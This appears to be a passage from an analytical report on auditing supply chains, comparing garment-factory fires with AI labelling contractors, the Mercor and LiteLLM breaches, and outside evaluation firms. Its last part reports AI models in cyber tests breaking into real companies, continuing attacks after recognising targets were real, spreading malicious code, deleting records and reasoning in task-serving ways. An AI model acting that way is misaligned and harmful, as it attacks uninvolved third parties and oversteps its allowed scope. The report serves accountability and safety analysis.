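An AI developer that judges a small testing firm by its record of security breaches has even less evidence than a client that judges a small contractor by its injury record, because serious breaches are much rarer than injuries. Firms with very different levels of risk could all go a couple of years without a breach.

### How an order reached Tazreen

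In November 2012 a fire at Tazreen Fashions, a clothing factory near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killed more than 100 people. Clothes meant for a big American retailer were found in the building. According to Caro and colleagues, the retailer's order had gone to an authorised factory and then reached Tazreen through unauthorised subcontracting.

Tazreen is the clearest case of work being done somewhere other than at the approved supplier. The retailer's inspectors could not have learned about Tazreen's fire exits by examining the authorised factory, however carefully they did it. The retailer could have discovered the problem only by tracing where the order went.

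Caro and colleagues rely on a 2015 trade-press article, and their summary does not name the other companies that handled the order or explain why the supplier passed it on. The clothes prove that the order reached Tazreen, but not who had agreed to it. Brands have an interest in describing such subcontracting as unauthorised. In Cambodia in 2014, brands linked to an unsafe factory also said that suppliers had rerouted their orders without permission. More than a third of the middleman's orders went to unauthorised subcontractors, so that excuse is often believable. It is less convincing from a brand that has used the same supplier for years, because a supplier's past behaviour predicted its later behaviour so well.

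*Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Clean Clothes Campaign, counts Tazreen among the factories that auditing companies had assessed and declared safe. If so, an audit missed the danger, which is a separate failure from a retailer not knowing that its clothes were in the building.

### Who inspected Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 more than 250 people died in a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. Unlike Tazreen, Ali Enterprises had its own certificate, and its main customer knew its clothes were made there, but one company had handed the factory's inspection to another.

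Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* sets out the chain, and *Responsibility Outsourced* (Finnegan 2013), a report for the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, gives much the same account.

| Organisation | Role | Contact with the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Social Accountability International (SAI) | Created the SA8000 standard | Did not inspect it |
| Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS) | Accredited the certifier | Did not inspect it |
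| RINA, an Italian certification company | Issued the certificate on 20 August 2012 | Did not send its own staff |
| RI&CA, a company in Pakistan | Carried out the audit for RINA in June and July 2012 | Disputed |
| KiK, a German discount retailer | Bought most of the factory's output | Relied on other companies' audits |

SAAS had assessed RINA but had not accredited RI&CA, on which the judgement about the factory depended. Anyone who looked up the certificate would have found an accredited certifier's name on it. The foreword to Finnegan's report says that the auditing industry had copied the structure of the corporations it was supposed to monitor.

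It is not certain that anyone from RI&CA entered the building. A news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes two inspectors visiting the factory to examine working conditions, but Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory* reports an allegation that RI&CA never went there. RINA later cited photographs that it claimed showed emergency exits and evacuation plans, which suggests that someone had been inside. The allegation remains unproven, and the case against the audit does not depend on it.

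A federal report on the fire found that the factory had no fire alarms, the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and grids covered the windows. The owners had illegally built a wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Police investigators estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building, but the factory had registered only 268 employees with the social security institution. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, the audit report had nevertheless described multiple safe emergency routes and enough firefighting equipment.

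RINA (2018) replied that the factory had met the standard when it was audited, and that conditions had changed in the two months before the fire. This could be true of some of the faults. A manager can quickly lock a door or remove a fire extinguisher, and one former worker said that the factory put up its extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. It is harder to believe that the factory removed an alarm system or added a whole floor in two months. Outsiders cannot check RINA's claim against the audit report, which RINA says it cannot release for legal reasons.

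KiK had its own evidence that the factory was safe. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), it said that an independent company had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings remained. KiK said it then placed its orders in good faith and took the SA8000 certificate as further reassurance. If that is accurate, two separate auditing arrangements failed to prevent the same factory from becoming a fire trap. Subcontracting the inspection therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless KiK's auditor also subcontracted its inspections.

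After the fire, each organisation placed responsibility elsewhere. SAI and SAAS stated that RINA was ["solely responsible for decisions at that facility"]. RINA said that responsibility for workplace safety lay first with the factory and then with the local authorities. KiK pointed to its auditors. The families of the dead had to pursue KiK in a German court and RINA through Italian prosecutors and a complaint procedure for multinational companies. In that procedure, the Italy National Contact Point (2020) recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture, without implying that it was liable, and match its checks to the risks when working in dangerous sectors. RINA offered scholarships for Pakistani schoolchildren but denied liability and declined to apologise.

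The scheme's reaction is perhaps the best evidence that it saw subcontracted inspection as a weakness. In December 2012 SAI and SAAS announced that their board had disallowed subcontracting in Pakistan and might extend the ban to other high-risk countries. SAI also arranged unannounced fire-safety inspections at its certified factories in Pakistan, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a case report by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal organisation that works with the victims' families. SAAS could have forbidden unaccredited inspectors and SAI could have arranged unannounced inspections before anyone died, because neither step required new knowledge about fire.

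### The case against social auditing

Critics regard Ali Enterprises as typical of social auditing, the business of checking factories for labour and safety violations. Their central complaint is that factory owners or brands usually hire and pay the auditor. ECCHR argues that a factory that wants a certificate without paying for improvements will look for a lenient auditor. Auditing companies compete for this work, so they have a reason to keep their standards and costs low. They also run very little legal risk if they do a poor job, even though workers may die as a result.

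The critics also object to how auditors work. Factories often know the date of the visit, and auditors may speak to workers only on the premises, where managers can find out what they said. Survivors of the Karachi fire recalled that managers had threatened to dismiss them if they did not lie to auditors about their working conditions. Plambeck and Taylor's model describes this behaviour, which cost the factory very little compared with hiring an alarm engineer.

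Another criticism is that brands demand good conditions and low prices at the same time. Kelly and colleagues cite an International Labour Organization survey in which 81 per cent of suppliers of textiles, clothing, leather and footwear had sold products below cost, mainly to secure future orders. They argue that auditing makes this worse by placing all the blame on the factory. The middleman's records give some support to the criticism of low prices, because lower prices did go with more unauthorised subcontracting. But the effect was small, and paying more would probably not have stopped most of the subcontracting.

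A factory closure in Honduras best illustrates the problem of independence. Russell Athletic closed the factory in 2008, after its 1,800 workers had formed a union. As Finnegan recounts, the union complained to two monitoring groups. The Worker Rights Consortium, which has union representatives on its board, found that the company had closed the factory because of the union. The Fair Labor Association, which the industry finances, hired two commercial firms, and both found that the company had closed it for ordinary business reasons. The company reopened the factory after months of pressure from the consortium and student campaigners. The reopening does not prove which finding was right, because a company may give in to a boycott whatever its original motives. But the two groups reached opposite conclusions, and each conclusion suited that group's supporters.

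Certifiers mainly argue that critics expect too much of them. RINA maintained in the Italian proceedings that it had followed the accreditation rules and standards, and it insists that an auditor does not enforce the law. This defence has some merit, since a certifier has no power to close a factory, and Pakistan's authorities, who did, had not prevented an illegal floor. But it also weakens the case for relying on certificates. If a factory can pass an audit in July and be dangerously unsafe by September, its certificate gives buyers little assurance by then.

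Nearly all the critical evidence comes from trade unions and campaigners, who have a stake in the outcome. Finnegan's report, written for a union federation, concludes that unions protect workers better than auditors do. That may well be true, but it needs support from independent sources too. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Kelly and colleagues draw on more than 200 documented auditing failures, collected over thirty years, in an industry that issues tens of thousands of reports and certificates every year. Many more failures must have gone undocumented, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from failures alone. The collection also leaves out audits that worked, such as one that led a factory to install a fire alarm.

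Some of the critics' claims about harm go beyond their evidence. Finnegan asserts that auditors could have saved hundreds of lives by telling workers and governments about dangerous factories. Some workers might have refused to go in, or an inspector might have acted. But many of the workers in Karachi already knew about the locked doors and needed the wages, and the state had failed to act on hazards that its own inspectors could have seen.

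### What nobody has compared

Even together, the middleman's records and the accounts of the fires cannot show whether unauthorised orders were more dangerous than the rest. The records include thousands of unauthorised orders but no accidents, and the accounts describe the danger in detail but cover only factories that burned. A comparison would require knowing how often fires break out in authorised and unauthorised factories that do similar work.

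It is also unclear what would have happened without any list or certificate. Perhaps the middleman's buyers would have placed many more of their orders in unsafe buildings, in which case getting almost two-thirds of the orders into inspected buildings was an achievement. Or perhaps the list itself encouraged some of the secrecy. Caro and colleagues heard of an advanced factory in China that had stayed off the list because certification was too burdensome. Every order it sewed for an authorised supplier counted as unauthorised, although the factory might have joined the list if the process had been simpler.

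Factories in Bangladesh sent only 0.15 per cent of their orders to unauthorised subcontractors, compared with 48 per cent in China and 54.5 per cent in Vietnam. Auditing might explain the low figure, because after the Rana Plaza collapse brands had signed agreements that required more inspections in Bangladesh and paid for repairs. But the middleman has no data on unauthorised subcontracting from before the collapse to compare with this figure. Its Bangladeshi suppliers may have been unusually reliable all along, or they may have been more afraid than suppliers elsewhere to admit where the work had gone.

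## Data-labelling contractors: breach reports and workers' accounts

AI developers do not publish records like the clothing middleman's, so most of what outsiders know about labelling contractors comes from security breaches, lawsuits and workers' accounts. A breach in March 2026 reached Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and exposed a chain of suppliers three tiers deep. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers.

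### From a security scanner to Mercor

Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect their software to AI models. The attack had started with one of LiteLLM's suppliers, Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. On 19 March, someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, according to TechInformed.

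LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically when preparing its releases. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses in that process. LiteLLM had not fixed Trivy to a known version, so it could pick up a new one without anyone checking it. It kept its publishing passwords where other software in the process could read them, and it ran every step in one shared environment. The attackers could therefore use the malicious Trivy to steal the passwords and publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

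| Distance from the AI developer | Supplier | What it supplied | What happened in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier one | Mercor | Training data written by experts | Confirmed a breach |
| Tier two | LiteLLM | Software that connects programs to AI models | Attackers published two malicious versions |
| Tier three | Aqua Security | Trivy, a security scanner | Attackers published malicious versions |

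The malicious versions collected passwords and access keys from any computer that ran them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates their release to 24 March and estimates that they were available for about 40 minutes. Some news reports give 27 March, when LiteLLM published its fuller explanation. Forty minutes was long enough to do a lot of damage. TechInformed cites about 3.5 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day at the end of March, and at that rate people and automated systems would download it about 97,000 times in 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would be of older, safe versions. But some victims had never chosen LiteLLM, because another program they used had installed it for them.

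Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a stolen archive from the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A company's appearance in the archive does not prove that anyone broke into its systems, but the number of domains suggests how many organisations shared this supplier.

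An auditor working from an AI developer's contracts would find Mercor but could easily miss LiteLLM, because an engineer can install free software in a few seconds without signing anything or telling the purchasing department. To find LiteLLM, the auditor would need a list of the software on Mercor's computers. To find the security scanner, the auditor would then have to ask what LiteLLM used to build its releases, and few auditors of an AI developer would think to ask that.

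### What Mercor lost

Lapsus$, a criminal group that extorts companies, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. Nolan reports that the group published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer her questions about the claims, and it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. The thieves probably got in through the LiteLLM attack, but the public evidence does not show each step between the malicious software and the stolen files.

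The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the data down, based on court filings and the hackers' claims, into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The data may include the names and US Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

The AI developers that used Mercor worried instead that its files may have revealed how they choose training data and what instructions they give the people who label it. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects, and Anthropic had made no public comment on its exposure by early April. On 23 April a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the pause was still in force, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026),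 which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

Mercor is a shared supplier, and separate audits miss this kind of simultaneous loss. An auditor who checked only Meta's project would have had no reason to ask what a thief could learn by taking several clients' files at once.

Workers began to sue almost immediately. Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a proposed class action in California on 1 April, and by 23 April Mercor faced at least seven. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some also object to Mercor's earlier practices, such as monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients. Mercor "strongly" disputes what it calls speculative claims, and says it complies with all relevant laws.

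The judgment-proof model does not obviously fit Mercor. If a court awarded $1,000 to each of 40,000 people, the total would be $40 million, and Mercor had raised $350 million only six months earlier. It could probably compensate its workers, but it might not be able to compensate several of the world's richest companies for lost trade secrets. LiteLLM probably fits the model better, since it supplies free software to thousands of organisations and could hardly pay for all their losses.

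Mercor also risked losing clients, as Meta's pause shows. But OpenAI carried on working with it, perhaps because a developer in the middle of a project cannot quickly replace a few thousand specialists.

### LiteLLM's certificates and the accusations against Delve

According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's website advertised certification to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web mentions any security certificate held by Mercor, so LiteLLM is the only company in this chain whose credentials can be compared with what happened.

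The technology news site TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had obtained its credentials with the help of Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing for such audits. An anonymous writer called deepdelver had already accused the company, in *Delve*, of selling "fake compliance". According to DigitalToday's summary of the allegations, Delve generated false data and used auditors who conducted only formal reviews, which misled customers about how secure they were.

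Delve denied this on 20 March, four days before the attack on LiteLLM. It said that it does not carry out audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors write the final opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. It later offered customers free re-audits and independent security tests. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, quietly dropped Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). An investor may drop a company to avoid embarrassment, so this does not prove the accusations. Neither does the attack on LiteLLM, because a company with honest audit reports can still be hacked.

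One of the lawsuits nevertheless connects all three companies. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed class action in which five job applicants and workers claim that Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM negligently failed to protect their information. The article calls Delve a vendor of Mercor, whereas the reports about LiteLLM's certification mention Delve only as a vendor of LiteLLM.

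To blame Delve for the breach, the plaintiffs would presumably need to show that a proper audit would have prevented it, which may be difficult. A good auditor could have noticed that LiteLLM left its publishing passwords where other software could read them. But auditors check samples, and they test the controls the company describes to them. An auditor could have confirmed that LiteLLM scanned its code for security flaws and counted the scanner in the company's favour.

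The arrangement resembles the one at Ali Enterprises, where the company named on the certificate had not sent its own staff to the factory. Delve says in its defence that someone else wrote the audit opinions. If so, a customer could not judge the worth of LiteLLM's report from Delve's name, and needed to know who the auditor was and roughly how it worked.

### A new audit and a second attack

On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek both credentials again, using Vanta, a rival of Delve, and an independent auditor of its own choosing. On 8 September it announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the recertification was complete. The announcement does not mention ISO 27001, which the March plan had included.

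Six weeks later, on 21 October, attackers took over LiteLLM's release process again and published another malicious version. It stayed on the main public download site for 1 hour and 44 minutes, more than twice as long as the versions in March. The attackers also replaced LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the software), which had been safe in March. Enterprise customers who used a private version were unaffected.

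After the first attack, LiteLLM started to sign its releases digitally so that users could check where they came from. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that in October its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Checking the signature would therefore have confirmed that the software came from LiteLLM without revealing that it was malicious.

The second attack weakens the idea that Delve was the main problem. LiteLLM had replaced its compliance company, hired an independent auditor and rebuilt its release process, and attackers still got in. A buyer who had insisted on a genuine SOC 2 report would have received one in September and been exposed in October. This does not show that the new auditor did a bad job, because a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended and no auditor promises that a company will never be hacked. In late November LiteLLM (2026) was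 still announcing that more security fixes were on the way, this time with help from the security firm Trail of Bits.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Mercor's stolen data may also have helped outsiders gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most closely restricted AI models of 2026. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding security flaws for a general release. In April it gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

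A small group in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. According to Bloomberg, the group was still using Mythos when the story appeared but had not used it for cyberattacks.

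Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The statement did not confirm the access, name the vendor or mention Mercor, so Bloomberg's reporting is the only source for the link to Mercor. The reports describe people using the model and do not suggest that anyone copied its weights, which would have been far worse.

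David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 organisations probably had access. He also claimed that China must already have obtained the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily an online group had obtained it.

If Bloomberg is right, the case shows that risk can spread between vendors in a way that a list of them would not reveal. A developer might rate its labelling contractor as a moderate risk because the contractor handles training data and never touches an unreleased model. It might rate the vendor that hosts the model as a high risk and inspect it carefully. But what thieves learn at the contractor can help them break into the hosting vendor, so an auditor who scores the two separately will underestimate the danger of a breach at the contractor.

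Limiting who can use a model is a safety measure, and Anthropic could reasonably have presented it as one to an auditor. Its value depended on both the 40 organisations Anthropic had chosen and the contractors who had some form of access.

### Pay, insecurity and surveillance

Workers at labelling contractors bear some risks even without a security breach. The trade union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). The median respondent earned $15 an hour and worked 29 hours a week, or about $22,600 over a full year. Some 86 per cent worried about paying their bills, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

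The survey does not give a reliable average for the industry because it was small and relied heavily on people a union could reach. Workers with complaints are also more likely to answer a union's questions. The survey does show that low pay in data work is not confined to poor countries.

Mercor recruits more qualified people, but their work can be just as insecure. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, drawing on an investigation by *New York Magazine*, describes very long shifts, inexperienced managers and contracts that ended without warning. In November 2025, contractors accused Mercor of dismissing them, then offering them another project at a much lower hourly rate. Before the breach, Mercor had already faced three class actions in seven months over its use of independent contractors.

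An independent contractor generally has fewer legal protections than an employee, and the hiring company can end the work more easily when a client cancels a project. The developer also benefits, because it can order a large amount of specialist work for a few weeks and then stop without dismissing anyone itself.

The alleged surveillance at Mercor also results from hiring people remotely. A client that pays by the hour wants to know that a lawyer in another city is working, and screenshots are an easy way to check, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. But each screenshot adds to the data that a thief could steal. If the lawsuits' claims about what Mercor stored are accurate, the company protected its clients against slow workers by building a large collection of sensitive data about those workers.

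Security auditors might have told Mercor to store less of this material, but they would not have assessed whether $15 an hour was enough to live on, which is a matter for labour schemes such as Fairwork's.

### Disturbing material and OpenAI's contract with Sama

Some workers also have to read or watch disturbing material. The best-known case began in late 2021, when OpenAI hired Sama, a company with offices in Kenya, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, torture, suicide and other violence. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a system that would detect such material and keep it out of ChatGPT.

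Billy Perrigo of *Time* examined the contracts and workers' payslips for *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (2023). OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, or roughly 11 to 16 per cent of that rate. Sama replied that the rate had to cover all its costs, including buildings and managers, and that workers could earn more than Perrigo had reported.

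Four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of child abuse. They said they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. They had access to counsellors but found the sessions unhelpful and hard to attend because of pressure to work faster. Sama disputed this, saying trained therapists were available at any time. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early.

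Four interviews cannot show how many of the few dozen workers on the project suffered lasting harm. But the payslips and contracts are strong evidence about pay, and Sama's decision to leave early suggests the company itself found the work hard to justify.

OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care. It added that it had believed workers could refuse disturbing material without penalty. OpenAI may have believed this, but it would have needed to speak to workers away from their managers to find out whether they felt able to refuse, a problem auditors also had in Karachi.

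This case is a closer example of displaced risk than the Mercor breach. The work at Sama was safety work, and it probably made ChatGPT less likely to produce abusive text. An auditor who scored only ChatGPT's answers would have credited OpenAI with the improvement but missed the harm that had moved to people in Nairobi. Total harm may still have fallen, given how many people use ChatGPT. Either way, the workers could have benefited from higher pay, shorter shifts and counselling they could actually attend.

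### How layers of contractors hide the workers

A developer can hire a labelling company, which hires a staffing agency, which hires the worker. Google's chain is one of the few that reporters have described in detail. GlobalLogic, an engineering services company, supplied Google with people who rated and improved the answers of its AI products, and recruited some of them through other firms. In *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025), Varsha Bansal of *Wired* reported that specialist raters earned $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic had hired them directly, and $18 to $22 for the same work if they came through another contractor.

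That is a difference of about $10 an hour between people doing the same job for the same client. An average rate in a report from GlobalLogic would hide it. A visit to GlobalLogic's own employees would not reveal it either, because they could truthfully say they earned about $30.

Mercor's workers often did not know whose AI they were training. According to Futurism, the company kept them "fully in the dark" about this. Developers have a plausible reason for the secrecy, since a worker who knows the client could tell a competitor what it is building. But the secrecy also deprives the client of an almost free source of information, because workers who do not know the client cannot warn it that instructions are dangerous, that colleagues are sharing accounts or that a manager has sent files to another firm.

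Secrecy of this kind differs from unauthorised subcontracting, where clothing brands often claimed not to know that their orders had gone elsewhere. Google knew that GlobalLogic used subcontractors, and a developer that hires Mercor knows that independent contractors will do the work. But a developer can know that another tier exists without knowing who works there, what they earn or how they are treated.

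Google told Bansal that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that these companies were responsible for their employment and working conditions. Google also said that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct. Such an audit might find illegal pay or unsafe offices. But if the code does not require equal pay for the same work, an auditor could see the $10 gap between the two payrolls and correctly report that GlobalLogic had complied.

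## Evaluation contractors: the 2026 incidents at a shared testing firm

Unlike labelling contractors, who may never touch the model they help to train, evaluation contractors work directly with the model, often before release and with some of its safeguards switched off. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. By late September OpenAI, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also attacked real systems in Irregular's tests.

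### Why developers send dangerous models to outsiders

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company uses outside testers because they offer more varied test environments than it could build alone and because their assessments are independent. When Irregular tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, it concluded that neither posed a significant risk as a tool for cyberattacks. Buyers and regulators have more reason to believe this conclusion from Irregular than from OpenAI.

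Irregular is not fully independent, though. It calls the developers its customers, so its position resembles that of a factory auditor paid by the factory. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, said that working inside AI companies gave Irregular "unprecedented access", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Such access helps a tester find problems, but may make it reluctant to embarrass its clients.

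Testers switch off safeguards such as classifiers, which detect and block requests for help with things like cyberattacks. A tester who leaves classifiers on learns how well they work, but little about what an attacker could do after getting round them. In the tests at Irregular, Anthropic's models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring, although they kept their safety training. Anthropic acknowledges that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It also believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks.

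### An open connection and a real company's name

Irregular is an Israeli company that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023. It has about 35 employees, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The test machines were connected to the internet, but Anthropic's instructions to Claude described a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

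Irregular made another mistake in an exercise designed to test whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. It had invented the company's name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions included the simulated target's addresses, and in most runs the models stayed there. In a handful, they attacked the real website instead.

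The shared name would have done no harm in a sealed environment. The open connection was dangerous even without the shared name, because two of Anthropic's models attacked organisations whose names had nothing to do with the exercise. No outsider had broken into the test environment, unlike in the reported misuse of Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor.

### What Anthropic found in its records

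On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began to review its own test records only after that disclosure. It started on 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs hit the company with the shared name, so there were three incidents at three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the three by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

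The models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the shared name. In all four runs, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on a public software site, and the program ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Mythos 5 used what it collected from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

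This first review missed a set of runs, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation. The runs included a January 2026 incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how the model accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to abandon the task, and then took over an unrelated third party's machine.

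Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident on 9 September. By then it had extended its search far beyond its cyber tests, scanning about 481 million transcripts, and had found nothing else as serious. The total was now seven runs, so the figure of 1 in 23,500 covers only the first search. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which it had mentioned in July.

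### Who told whom

Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected organisations about the problem on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its disclosure. Meta and Google also learned of their incidents from Irregular.

| Developer | How it found out | When the public found out | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reviewed its own records from 23 July | 30 July and 9 September | Break-ins at three organisations, then a fourth incident |
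| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August | A break-in at one real website |
| Meta | Irregular told it | First week of August | An attack on an outside company, with a full report to follow |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September | Break-ins at three companies in May |

Google had known about the incidents for about seven weeks. According to ANI's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, it told the three companies and the federal authorities but made nothing public until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Its Gemini model had guessed passwords in one run and found login details in public code repositories in two others. Google said disclosure was not warranted because the model had stopped each time it recognised a real company and had done no damage. It compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders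 to look for security flaws and rewards them for finding any. The comparison is weak because the three companies had not invited this testing.

Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular had already told Google, the fourth affected developer. It may have owed Google confidentiality, and it later said it had timed its report out of respect for its customers. But for another six weeks, anyone relying on public statements would have counted only three affected developers. Only Irregular could have known about all four, and it had commercial reasons to keep quiet.

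Anthropic's review also helped three of its competitors, which might otherwise have found their own incidents much later or not at all. When one developer checks a shared supplier, it does all the work and its rivals get much of the benefit, so each developer has some reason to wait for another to do the check.

### Where the accounts differ

The companies agree that the tests had internet access, although the models had been told otherwise. The companies disagree or are vague about much of the rest.

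Accounts differ on who first reported the problem. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that Irregular told all four developers in late July about incidents that had happened in May. That fits Google's case, but Anthropic says it told Irregular, and Anthropic's incidents date from January and April onwards. According to Globes, Irregular credited Anthropic with discovering the problem.

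A more important difference is the number of faulty tests. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and says every disclosure after Anthropic's refers to the same underlying issue. Anthropic describes three incidents in three different fictional scenarios. Both accounts can be accurate if the later disclosures all concern the test with the shared name, the one Opus 4.7 ran. OpenAI's and Google's descriptions do match that test. But Irregular's summary suggests that one badly named target caused all the incidents, when the connection was open in at least three scenarios.

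Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of "marketing spin" and of making several break-ins sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). His complaint has some basis, because Irregular has not published a total. Outsiders cannot get one by adding up the developers' figures, since several of their models may have attacked the same website. The partial counts also do not quite match, as Irregular mentions one case in which a model strayed to a second site with a similar name, whereas Google reported break-ins at two further companies.

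Irregular's explanation of when it published is also puzzling. It says it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but The Blaze dates the report to 14 August, five weeks before Google said anything in public. Further down, Irregular says only that it gave "some of the relevant parties" time to finish their disclosures, which fits that date better.

The accounts are also unclear on whether the root cause was a misconfiguration or a misunderstanding, and Anthropic uses both words. Lahav said in November that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", which suggests a technical slip at Irregular. But Irregular also promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers, which suggests that the two sides understood their agreement differently.

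An inspector who tested Irregular's network could have found a misconfiguration. If the problem was a misunderstanding, however, each company might have passed its own audit. Irregular could have shown that it was running a test with internet access, as some realistic tests require, and Anthropic could have shown that it had written instructions for a test without it. Someone would have had to compare Irregular's setup with Anthropic's instructions to find the fault.

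The parties disagree most about what the incidents show about the models. Irregular does not think the incident reveals anything notable about any particular model, because the website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. Google's vice president of security engineering said that Gemini had "acted appropriately". In July Anthropic also thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence, it concluded instead that its models had been reckless and had interpreted signs of the real internet in ways that suited their task. Making the danger clearer did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous.

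Anthropic's later explanation is more credible than the one it gave in July, because the July explanation put more of the blame on the test environment and Anthropic had good reason to prefer it. The later explanation also means that the vendor, Irregular, was only part of the problem. Irregular left the connection open, but the developers' own models used it.

### Thousands of runs in two or three days

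Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's figure of 1 in 23,500 is consistent with that. But Irregular does not say how many simulations it ran, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of incidents from this rate. If it ran a million, there could have been almost 100.

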